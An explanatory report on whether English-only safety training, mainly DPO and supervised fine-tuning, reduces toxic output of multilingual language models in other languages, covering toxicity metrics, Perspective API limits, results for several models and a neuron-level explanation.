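# Does English-only safety training make language models safer in other languages? Detoxification, harmlessness tuning and unlearning

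## What is English-only safety tuning, and how is it measured?

English-only safety tuning is training a multilingual language model to be safer using only English examples. It relies on cross-lingual transfer, which is a change in the model's behaviour in languages that the safety data didn't include. Researchers call the language of the safety data the source language, and the language they later test the model in the evaluation language. In a typical experiment, they tune a model on English examples of toxic and harmless text, then prompt it in Korean or Arabic and score its output.

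The mismatch arises because a model acquires its languages and its safety behaviour at different stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of unlabelled text, and picks up, to some degree, whatever languages that text contains. Some developers seek out many languages, as Cohere did with the 23 in its Aya 23 model. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mostly from English but can still write in many other languages. Safety behaviour mostly comes later, in fine-tuning, from far smaller sets of examples that people must write, collect or rank, and most of these are in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were exclusively in English. Repeating the work for every language is expensive, and *Cross-Lingual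 Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) notes that the data for it often exist only as translations from English.

A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training models, and a low-resource language has little. The cutoff between them is a convention. Krasnodębska and colleagues use a six-class scale that runs from "Winners" to "Left-Behinds", which are languages with almost no digital presence. They reviewed datasets chosen for going beyond English, yet 89.7% of these include a language from the top class and only 7.7% include one from the bottom.

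### Three aims that can come apart

This report covers three uses of safety training: detoxification, harmlessness tuning and unlearning. Detoxification trains a model to produce fewer insults, threats, slurs and other toxic text when it continues a prompt. A model without this training tends to continue a hateful rant with more of the same. A detoxified model can continue the prompt with less toxic text, without objecting to it. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) gives an example in which the tuned model continued a violent threat as though it were a quotation in a press release.

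Refusal training instead teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Developers often do this through harmlessness preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better. Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

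Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. Instructions for making nerve gas would pass a toxicity test if they contained no insults. A model that refuses to give those instructions may still hold every fact in them, and a rephrased request may bring the facts out. A model that has lost the chemistry can still be abusive. Unlearning is also the most demanding of the three across languages, because it fails if the facts can still be retrieved in even one language.

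There is some direct evidence that the first two differ. In its *PolygloToxicityPrompts* post, the research institute Ai2 describes comparing two automatic scorers on model outputs. Perspective API rates toxicity, while Llama Guard checks for unsafe content more broadly. Their scores were correlated, but Perspective was better at detecting explicit toxicity and hate speech, and Llama Guard caught subtler problems, such as links to inappropriate websites. Ai2 concluded that toxicity and safety need separate solutions.

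### Imitation and preference

The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate example texts. For each example, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to an answer y after a prompt x. This makes the example answer more probable. SFT doesn't use rejected answers, so it doesn't single out toxic text as something to avoid.

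Direct preference optimization (DPO) does have one. Each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Li and colleagues used 24,576 such examples, all in English, in which both answers are continuations of the prompt and the rejected one is toxic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that, for a single pair, comes to:

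loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

- π is the model in training.
- π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the preference training, usually the product of an earlier SFT stage.
- Each logarithm is a log-ratio. It is zero where training has changed nothing, positive where an answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative where it has become less probable.
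- β (beta) is a constant that scales the log-ratios. It comes from a penalty on drifting away from the reference model, and a larger β stands for a heavier penalty.
- The difference between the two scaled log-ratios is the margin.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The closer that number is to 1, the smaller the loss.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has −3. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios and the margin were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69, so the model has improved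 on this pair. The weight on the pair's gradient, σ(−margin), has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38, so the pair now has less influence on training. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest weights. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

The formula is derived from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to people's rankings and then trains the language model to earn high reward without straying too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that second problem, in which the best policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard model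 of pairwise preference, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The result is the loss above, which doesn't require training a reward model.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. Log-ratios of −1 and −6, for example, would also give a margin of 0.5. DPO can therefore make progress purely by suppressing the rejected text, which SFT cannot do directly. This difference matters for detoxification. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that SFT on non-toxic English comments raised toxicity. To check whether the data were at fault, they ran SFT on only the preferred halves of a DPO dataset, and toxicity rose again. DPO on the full pairs lowered it.

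### Toxic prompts and a toxicity scorer

Measuring detoxification requires prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text and a way to score the output. The multilingual prompts usually come from *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), which covers 28 languages. It started with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, an older English collection. Some were openly toxic, and the others looked milder but came from sentences that ended in toxicity. Professional translators then "transcreated" the prompts, keeping the intent and replacing American references with local ones where they could. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington might become Toussaint Louverture.

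For the languages other than English, the team added 50 to 100 culture-specific prompts. These had to contain no open profanity, be hard to translate into English, and be able to lead to something a native speaker would find offensive. In Thailand, for instance, a bland question about the role of a monarch can lead to offensive text, because criticism of the royal family is taboo and legally risky. A multilingual block list of toxic terms caught only about 24% of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, and fewer of the culture-specific ones than of the translated ones. But most of the collection is American in origin, and Li and colleagues did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity their training removed.

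Their procedure is now common. The model writes 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, drawing each token at random from the more probable candidates. With about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, each model produces about 425,000 continuations. That is far too many for people to read, so Li and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues both used Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the single multilingual model behind the service, which reads text character by character, without a fixed vocabulary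 of words.

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, which researchers usually interpret as the likelihood that a reader would find the text toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, warn against relying on this interpretation because the score corresponds to neither severity nor the level of agreement among human annotators. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean a text is twice as bad as one scoring 0.4. They also note that Jigsaw normalised the score on an artificial sample that was half toxic and half harmless.

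The scorer's scale also differs between languages, and it can miss abuse in some of them. In *Toxic Bias*, German text received significantly higher scores than text in other languages, and this held across translations. Hartmann and colleagues cite an opposite case, in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model could therefore look clean in Hindi because the scorer misses Hindi abuse. Comparing one language before and after training is safer than comparing two languages, but it still leaves out abuse that the scorer doesn't detect.

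Scores for the same text have also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without issuing version numbers. When one team rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from papers written in different years may therefore not be comparable. Nobody will be able to check them by rescoring after the service ends on 31 December 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

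Perspective's language coverage also limits this whole line of research. Li and colleagues could test only the languages it supports, all of which they class as high- or mid-resource, so their toxicity results provide no evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Burmese.

### From scores to metrics

Three summary numbers recur. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) characterised models with two of them, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, both over 25 continuations per prompt.

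- Expected maximum toxicity (EMT): take the highest score among a prompt's continuations, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.
- Average toxicity: the mean score of all continuations.

Take two invented prompts with four continuations each.

| Prompt | Scores | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more? | Mean |
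|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.30 | No | 0.15 |

EMT is (0.70 + 0.30)/2 = 0.50. Toxicity probability is one prompt in two, or 50%. Average toxicity is 1.80/8 = 0.225, which is much lower because it uses all eight scores, while EMT and toxicity probability use only the highest score for each prompt. EMT and toxicity probability also rise with the number of samples. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, toxicity probability with 25 continuations per prompt would be about 40%, even though only about 2% of the continuations would be toxic.

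A model can also lower these numbers in a Korean test by no longer writing in Korean, so Neplenbroek and colleagues compute EMT only over continuations in the language of the prompt.

Researchers measure refusal with two metrics. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely, so 30 unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests is a rate of 15%. A person or another model has to judge each answer, and the judge may be less reliable in some languages than in others. Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers need both because a useless model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but its over-refusal rate would be 100%.

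Papers that use the same benchmark can report different quantities. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also uses RTP-LX but reports attack success rates, which are 2.31% in English and 3.92% in German for an instruction-tuned Llama 8B model before any further safety training. These rates are the share of answers that are unsafe, so they are not comparable to toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts whose worst continuation scores above a toxicity threshold.

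### What researchers expected

In 2023 and early 2024, there was little reason to expect English safety training to transfer well to other languages. Several studies had found that models with mostly English safety training refused harmful requests much less reliably in other languages, and Li and colleagues note that this was true even in Chinese, for which text is plentiful. Preference tuning for other purposes had mixed results. English-heavy tuning had made models worse at question answering in other languages, but a reward model trained on English summarization also worked in other languages.

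There was little earlier evidence on detoxification itself. In 2023, Dementieva and colleagues tried cross-lingual transfer on a related task, rewriting toxic sentences as neutral ones. Li and colleagues cite that work as showing limited transfer with supervised fine-tuning, while Neplenbroek and colleagues cite it as showing that transfer can happen. Multilingual models clearly needed detoxification. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) tested them on prompts from the web and found high toxicity in every language, which tended to be worse in languages with fewer resources.

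Developers had assumed that making a model less toxic in a given language required data in that language, so a less toxic model in Hindi would need toxic and non-toxic examples in Hindi. Because original collections of such text rarely existed in the target languages, they translated English collections into each one.

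## How much does it reduce toxic text in other languages?

English-only DPO cut toxicity in every model Li and colleagues tested. Before the training, the six models wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46% to 64% of prompts, averaged over 17 languages. Afterwards, they did so for 4% to 23%.

The training data make this more surprising. The prompts in the 24,576 preference pairs are ordinary English passages from Wikipedia, with synthetic continuations. In one example from Neplenbroek and colleagues, the prompt lists a song's chart positions in several countries. The preferred continuation describes how well the song did, and the rejected one includes a swear word. The test prompts are very different. Most come from web text, and about 40% contain toxic words. The models therefore had to generalize from encyclopedia prompts to hostile ones, as well as from English to languages such as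 Korean and Arabic.

### Results for six models

The models differ in size and pre-training languages. mGPT and BLOOM were pre-trained on many languages, and the Llama models mostly on English. DPO updated every weight in mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. In the four larger models, it trained only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model while the original weights stay fixed.

| Model | What DPO updated | EMT | Toxicity probability | Average toxicity |
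|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All weights | 0.502 → 0.157 | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.121 → 0.028 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All weights | 0.493 → 0.185 | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.122 → 0.033 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Adapters | 0.517 → 0.269 | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.139 → 0.054 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Adapters | 0.557 → 0.314 | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.142 → 0.061 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Adapters | 0.613 → 0.298 | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.184 → 0.063 |
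| Aya-23 (8B) | Adapters | 0.559 → 0.303 | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.150 → 0.062 |

The 17 languages include English, but English alone can't explain these averages. Even if mGPT's toxicity probability in English had fallen to zero, the other 16 languages would still average only 4.1%. Li and colleagues trained mGPT with five random seeds and averaged the results, so its figures don't depend on a single run.

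The apparent improvement depends on the metric. For mGPT, toxicity probability fell by 92%, average toxicity by 77% and EMT by 69%. For Aya-23, the reductions were closer together, at 59%, 59% and 46%. Toxicity probability exaggerates small changes near its threshold of 0.5. If the score of a prompt's most toxic continuation drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the prompt no longer counts as toxic, even though the score fell by only 0.1.

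The size of the reduction also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model's weights. Li and colleagues trained mGPT at five rates, from 1e-7 to 1e-5, and found that higher rates removed more toxicity but made the text somewhat less fluent. The 3.9% comes from one setting, and a developer who cared more about fluency would have chosen a lower rate and ended up with a higher number.

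### How many of the texts are toxic?

Toxicity probability counts prompts, so mGPT's 46.8% is not the share of its continuations that were toxic. To get a rough idea of that share, suppose that every continuation has the same chance p of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^25, which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25).

Before training, P = 0.468 gives p ≈ 2.5%, or about one text in 40. After training, P = 0.039 gives p ≈ 0.16%, or about one in 630. For Aya-23, p falls from about 3.3% to 1.1% by the same calculation.

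These figures are too low because some prompts lead to toxic text much more often than others. The model samples each continuation separately, so the 25 continuations of a given prompt are independent. But a threat full of slurs leads to toxic text far more often than a bland sentence does, so toxic continuations cluster on the worst prompts. Toxicity probability counts such a prompt once, whether one of its continuations is toxic or all 25 are.

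If 40% of prompts had a 20% chance of producing a toxic continuation on each draw, and the other 60% had a 0.5% chance, toxicity probability would be about 47%, almost exactly mGPT's starting figure. But 8.3% of the continuations would be toxic, more than three times the 2.5% from the simple formula.

Before training, mGPT's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.121. A toxic continuation scores at least 0.5, so at most about 24% of them can have been toxic. After training, only 3.9% of prompts produced any toxic continuations, so the share of continuations that were toxic can't exceed 3.9%. The true share was therefore between 2.5% and 24% before training and between 0.16% and 3.9% after it. These ranges overlap a little, but the average score, which uses every continuation, also fell by more than three-quarters.

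All of these rates come from prompts that researchers picked to provoke toxic text. In everyday use, where most prompts are harmless, the rates should be lower both before and after training.

### Do adapters explain the smaller drops in larger models?

In the two models where DPO could change all the weights, toxicity probability fell by 92% and 86%. In the four larger models, it fell by 59% to 71%. Li and colleagues think the smaller drop is "very likely" due to QLoRA, the adapter method they used to save memory. QLoRA compresses the original weights and freezes them. It adds two thin matrices alongside each weight matrix, and their product acts as a correction to the frozen weights. Training adjusts only these added matrices, which in these experiments made up less than 2% of the parameters. The thin matrices also limit the correction's rank (here to 64), which restricts the form it can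 take.

The gap is less clear in absolute terms. Llama 3's toxicity probability fell by 44.1 percentage points, more than mGPT's 42.9. But Llama 3 started much higher and still wrote something toxic for a fifth of the prompts after training.

The main results can't isolate the effect of the adapters, because the larger models also differ from mGPT in size, architecture and pre-training data. In a better test, reported in an appendix, Li and colleagues trained BLOOM-1.7B twice with the same settings and number of steps, once in full and once with QLoRA. The QLoRA version remained more toxic. Both versions started from the same model, so size can't explain the difference, and adapters do seem to weaken detoxification.

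That doesn't settle how much of the gap the adapters explain. Both versions of BLOOM-1.7B used the same learning rate, but adapters often need a higher one than full training does, so the QLoRA version may have learned less in the time it had. In the main experiment, the larger models could train for up to 20 passes over the data instead of five, which may have made up for some of this. The missing experiment is full DPO training of a 7B or 8B model. If it brought Llama 3 down to around 5%, adapters would be the main cause, and if Llama 3 stayed near 20%, the cause would lie in the model.

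Adapters can't explain all of the variation, because four models that all used them ended up between 14.5% and 23.2%. Aya-23 finished highest, even though it covers 23 languages.

### A second test on instruction-tuned models

Most people use models that developers have already tuned to follow instructions, often with some safety training. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked whether English detoxification still helps these models. They first tested seven of them and excluded three that often answered in the wrong language. The other four still produced a lot of toxic text in languages other than English, with EMT between about 0.47 and 0.54.

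They then trained three versions of each model with QLoRA, using only English data. The first was trained with DPO on the pairs that Li and colleagues used. The second was trained with SFT on about 95,000 reader comments from news websites, chosen because fewer than 10% of annotators had called them toxic. The third was trained with SFT on only the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs. The table gives EMT in the non-English languages, counting only continuations in the language of the prompt.

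| Model | Before | SFT on harmless comments | SFT on preferred continuations | DPO on full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 (8B) | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| Gemma 2 IT (9B) | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |

DPO lowered toxicity in all four models, and SFT raised it in all four on both datasets. For the two Aya models and Llama 3.1, DPO cut EMT by 37% to 41%. Counting continuations in every language gives nearly the same result (for Llama 3.1, EMT fell from 0.551 to 0.367), so wrong-language output doesn't explain the drop.

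Gemma 2 is the exception, as its EMT fell by only 11%, or by 8% from the starting value of 0.481 that Neplenbroek and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper. Neither a low starting point nor adapters can explain this, because Aya Expanse started slightly lower and improved by 40%, and all four models had adapters. DPO on these pairs evidently works much better on some models than on others.

Both studies tested Aya 23. Li and colleagues found that its EMT fell from 0.559 to 0.303. Neplenbroek and colleagues, who included continuations in all languages, found that it fell from 0.550 to 0.323. The sets of languages differ slightly because the second average leaves out English, but the results are close for separate teams using a scorer that changes over time. Neplenbroek and colleagues made a single pass over the data, while Li and colleagues allowed up to 20, so extra training with adapters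 seems to have made little difference.

### What do the rejected examples add?

Since SFT failed even on the preferred halves of DPO's own pairs, the natural conclusion is that the rejected continuations make the difference.

The training pairs may plausibly explain this. The preferred text in each pair is a harmless continuation of a harmless Wikipedia passage, so a model can imitate it well by continuing in the tone of the prompt, as language models already do. Imitating such text doesn't teach the model to change tone when the prompt is hostile, and a model that has learned to match the tone of its prompt will answer abuse with abuse. DPO compares two continuations of the same passage. They share a topic and much of their style, so toxicity is the most consistent difference between them, and DPO lowers the probability of the toxic one. Li and colleagues trace the effect to a small set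 of neurons that promote toxic words in many languages and become less active after DPO.

The models' continuations fit this account. One of the study's authors and an outside annotator read continuations of the prompts that had produced the most and least toxic text. Models trained with SFT on the preferred continuations wrote the most openly abusive text, including slurs. Models trained with SFT on reader comments often repeated the toxic parts of the prompt. Models trained with DPO tended to present the prompt as something another person had said. After one string of insults in English, the DPO version of Aya Expanse attributed the abuse to a Canadian family with a message to deliver. The original models had also done this in their least toxic continuations, so DPO seems to have made it more common.

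However, SFT and DPO weren't compared under the same training settings. Neplenbroek and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times higher for SFT (3e-4) than for DPO (1e-5), and the two methods used different optimizers (the rule that turns gradients into updates). DPO also uses a reference model to discourage large changes, while SFT doesn't. SFT may therefore have raised toxicity partly because it changed the models more. Llama 3.1's scores are some evidence for this, since most of the change came in the first 20% to 30% of training with SFT but built up gradually with DPO.

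Larger changes could do harm by weakening the safety training these models already had. That can't be the whole explanation, because Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which hadn't been instruction-tuned. DPO again worked better, and SFT on the preferred continuations again failed to reduce toxicity.

It is reasonable to think that rejected examples matter a good deal, but it is unknown how much of the gap between SFT and DPO they account for. Running SFT at DPO's lower learning rate would help answer this, as would running DPO with rejected continuations that are bad in some other way, such as being off-topic. If toxicity didn't fall in the second experiment, that would show that DPO's effect depends on the rejected text being toxic. SFT on non-toxic text has reduced toxicity in earlier English-only research, so its failure here may depend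 on the data and the models.

### Training in other languages

English is the usual source language because the data exist, but it may not be the best one. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one language at a time and tested each on seven: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used SFT on just 300 sentences per language, each a neutral rewrite of a toxic one. They then asked the models to complete toxic sentences and averaged their Perspective scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

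For Aya Expanse, the average over the seven languages was 23.05 before training. The source language made a large difference to what happened next.

| Source language | Average toxicity after training | Languages in which toxicity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12.64 | 7 of 7 |
| German | 13.74 | 7 of 7 |
| Arabic | 20.71 | 5 of 7 |
| Russian | 22.59 | 4 of 7 |
| English | 25.02 | 3 of 7 |
| Chinese | 31.26 | 0 of 7 |
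| Hindi | 32.62 | 1 of 7 |

English training made the model slightly more toxic on average. Most of the increase came from Chinese, where the score rose from 22.4 to 35.3. (The column labels in the paper's table are shifted by one place, so this figure appears under Russian.) Even in English, the score fell by less than two points. Beniwal and colleagues report an average reduction of 2.34 points for English in their text, but their table gives that figure for Arabic.

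The English result agrees with Neplenbroek and colleagues, who also found that English SFT made Aya Expanse more toxic. The Spanish and German results are harder to explain if SFT fails because it lacks rejected examples. Spanish SFT lacked them too, yet it nearly halved toxicity across all seven languages. So SFT can reduce toxicity without any rejected text, at least on this test.

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity of script and to how much of each language the model saw in pre-training. They also report that training on Indo-European languages works better than training on others, but their table only partly supports this. Training on Hindi, which is Indo-European, did the most damage. Training on Arabic, which is not, worked better than training on English, Russian or Hindi.

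With only 300 sentences, the choice of sentences could explain as much of the variation as the language does. The test also favors the source language, because the toxic prompts in that language are the originals of the sentences the model had just trained on. It is safer to conclude that the effect of SFT on a small neutral dataset is unpredictable, and that a reduction in one pair of languages is weak evidence for a reduction in another.

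### Evidence from 2026

Work published in 2026 has mostly tried other methods or related tasks. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tests knowledge editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights to alter particular behaviour. After being edited using English examples, most models resisted far fewer attacks in other languages than in English. The main exception was Qwen2-7B edited with a method called DINM, which kept more of its protection. Another method, FT-M, showed almost no transfer in any model. These results don't contradict the DPO findings, because resisting an attack is closer to refusing a harmful request than to continuing a rude sentence politely. But they make it less likely that every detoxification method transfers across languages.

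*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) studies a model that processes other people's hateful text. English-only instruction tuning made a Qwen model worse at classifying hate speech in other languages but better at rewriting toxic sentences as neutral ones. Part of that gain came about because the untuned model had often translated the sentences into English without being asked, which lowered its score.

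*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) calls the cross-lingual transfer of safety "unreliable". All three researchers also worked on the single-language experiments with Aya Expanse, where transfer was most erratic. Their judgement covers refusal and toxicity detection as well as toxic continuations. It is too broad for English DPO, which reduced average toxicity in every model that the two main studies tested. On English DPO, the survey still relies on those two studies, whose newest models date from 2024, so it is unclear how well the result holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

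## Why does English training reach languages it never used?

One explanation is that a multilingual model uses many of the same parts of its network to produce toxic text in every language. If the parts that make an English slur more likely also make a Korean slur more likely, training that makes them less active on English text should make them less active on Korean text too. Li and colleagues found such shared neurons in mGPT, the 1.3-billion-parameter model that ended up least toxic after English DPO. Research on other models suggests that DPO works only partly through neurons like these, so they are probably not the whole explanation.

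### How a neuron promotes a word

A language model represents each input token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In each layer, an attention step first adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then adds the output of thousands of neurons. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that token's output vector (multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results). The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

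The feed-forward step is a weighted sum. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, a layer with n neurons adds

FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

- x is the residual stream when it reaches the feed-forward step.
- kⱼ is the key vector of neuron j. Its dot product with x is large when the stream contains the pattern that the neuron detects.
- f is the activation function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values close to zero.
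- aⱼ is the neuron's activation.
- vⱼ is the neuron's value vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

Newer models such as Llama 3 calculate the activation in a slightly different way, but the sum has the same form.

A neuron's direct contribution to a token's score is aⱼ(u · vⱼ), where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, vⱼ is its weight vector and u is the token's output vector. The prompt affects only aⱼ. Because u and vⱼ are fixed, researchers can take the dot product of vⱼ with every token's output vector and rank the tokens that the neuron promotes whenever it is active.

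An invented stream of two numbers can show how one change affects several languages, though real streams are much longer (1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium). Let the first number stand for hostility and the second for language, with 1 for English and −1 for Spanish. A hostile prompt gives the stream (0.5, 1) in English and (0.5, −1) in Spanish. Now add a neuron whose key and value vectors are both (2, 0). Because the key's second number is 0, language doesn't affect the activation, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1 in both cases. The neuron adds (2, 0), which makes the streams (2.5, 1) and (2.5, −1). The last column of the table shows the effect of lowering the activation to 0.2.

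| Prompt | Next word | Output vector | Score at activation 1 | Score at activation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | idiot | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| English | friend | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | idiota | (1, −1) | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | amigo | (0, −1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If one word's score is d higher than another's, it is e^d times as likely. Lowering the activation takes the insult from about 12 times as likely as the friendly word to about 2.5 times as likely. The effect is the same in both languages, even if the person who lowered the activation looked only at English.

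This works because the neuron's key vector responds to hostility in both languages and its value vector promotes the insult in both. If either vector worked only for English, lowering the activation on English text would not reduce insults in Spanish. Li and colleagues call this combination "dual multilinguality" and claim that mGPT's toxic neurons have it.

### Thirty-six neurons in mGPT

To find those neurons, Li and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a single vector used to detect toxicity. They averaged mGPT's final-layer stream over all the tokens of a comment, took the dot product with the probe, and turned the result into a probability that the comment was toxic. They used about 160,000 English comments, fewer than a tenth of them toxic, and held back 10% for checking. The probe classified 94.3% of the held-back comments correctly, but a detector that never called anything toxic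 would have scored about 90%. On a separate test set, the probe gave a toxic comment a higher score than a non-toxic one about 86% of the time.

They then compared the probe with the value vectors of all 196,608 neurons (24 layers of 8,192) and kept the 100 neurons whose vectors were closest to it in direction. When mGPT continued the English prompts from RTP-LX, only 36 of the 100 had an average activation above zero over the next 20 tokens, and the rest of the analysis depends on these 36.

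Several of them fit the claim about value vectors well. One promotes "porn" and "sex" along with the Malay "seks" and related words in Arabic and Russian. Another promotes "corrupt", "fraud", "propaganda" and the first syllables of the Russian word for "propaganda".

Li and colleagues could name no toxic theme for 16 of the 36 neurons, and some of those 16 promote capital letters or common word endings. Of the five neurons they labelled as sexual content, one mostly promotes ordinary words for women and girls, in languages from Greek to Swedish. Reducing that neuron's activity could make a model less likely to mention women at all. Dan and colleagues warn that detoxification can suppress identity-related expression, and this is one way it could happen. A neuron with no readable theme may still matter, since it can change what later layers do, but only some of the 36 fit the description of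 a neuron that promotes one offensive idea in many languages.

Li and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations while mGPT was writing, to test whether the neurons make the model toxic, which a list of promoted words doesn't show. They added 5 to the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content and gave the model the prompt "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The continuations had been harmless (in French, the speaker wanted to be a good man) and became obscene in all four languages. When they then lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, the average toxicity score across 17 languages fell by 82%, from 0.175 to 0.032.

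The starting score is higher than the 0.121 in the main experiment, probably because mGPT always chose the most probable token here instead of sampling. This drop is therefore hard to compare with DPO's, which was from 0.121 to 0.028. Still, the effect is large for about one neuron in 5,500.

The key vectors also seem to be multilingual. Li and colleagues selected the 36 neurons using English prompts, but before DPO the neurons had positive activations in many of the 17 languages. After English DPO, their average activation was lower in every language. A key vector can respond to hostile prompts in both Korean and English only if the prompts produce residual stream vectors that point in partly the same direction. Li and colleagues estimate this alignment by matching sentences with their translations, and use it to predict which languages benefit most.

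### What the intervention leaves open

These experiments show that the 36 neurons can control toxicity and that they are less active after DPO, but not that this reduced activity is the main way DPO lowers toxicity. Other changes DPO makes to the model may account for most of the drop.

The intervention can also affect these neurons more strongly than DPO can. mGPT's activation function, GELU, never outputs less than about −0.17, so DPO can silence a neuron but can't make its activation strongly negative. A researcher can do that by subtracting a large number from the activation. The neuron then adds the reverse of its value vector to the residual stream, which suppresses toxic words.

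Li and colleagues' method of choosing neurons also limits the conclusion. Each neuron had to point in the direction of an English probe and be active on English prompts. A neuron that promoted only Korean insults was therefore unlikely to be selected, so the search could find shared neurons but couldn't show how much of mGPT's toxicity they produce. The analysis also covers only one small model, and the Llama models, which were trained mostly on English, may organise toxicity differently.

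### How much of DPO's effect do toxic neurons explain?

The neuron account comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Li and colleagues also took their English preference pairs from this paper. Lee and colleagues produced the preferred text by letting GPT-2 continue a Wikipedia sentence normally, and the rejected text by using a technique called PPLM to push the model's activations towards a toxicity probe during generation. DPO on these pairs therefore trains a model to move away from the toxic direction.

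DPO cut GPT-2's average toxicity on a set of especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, yet it barely changed the weights. The weights before and after had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the model (1 would mean an identical direction), including in the toxic neurons' key and value vectors. But the stream reaching those neurons had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the region where their keys respond. In the two-number example, this is like earlier layers lowering the hostility number from 0.5 to 0.1. The activation would drop from 1 to 0.2 without any change to the neuron.

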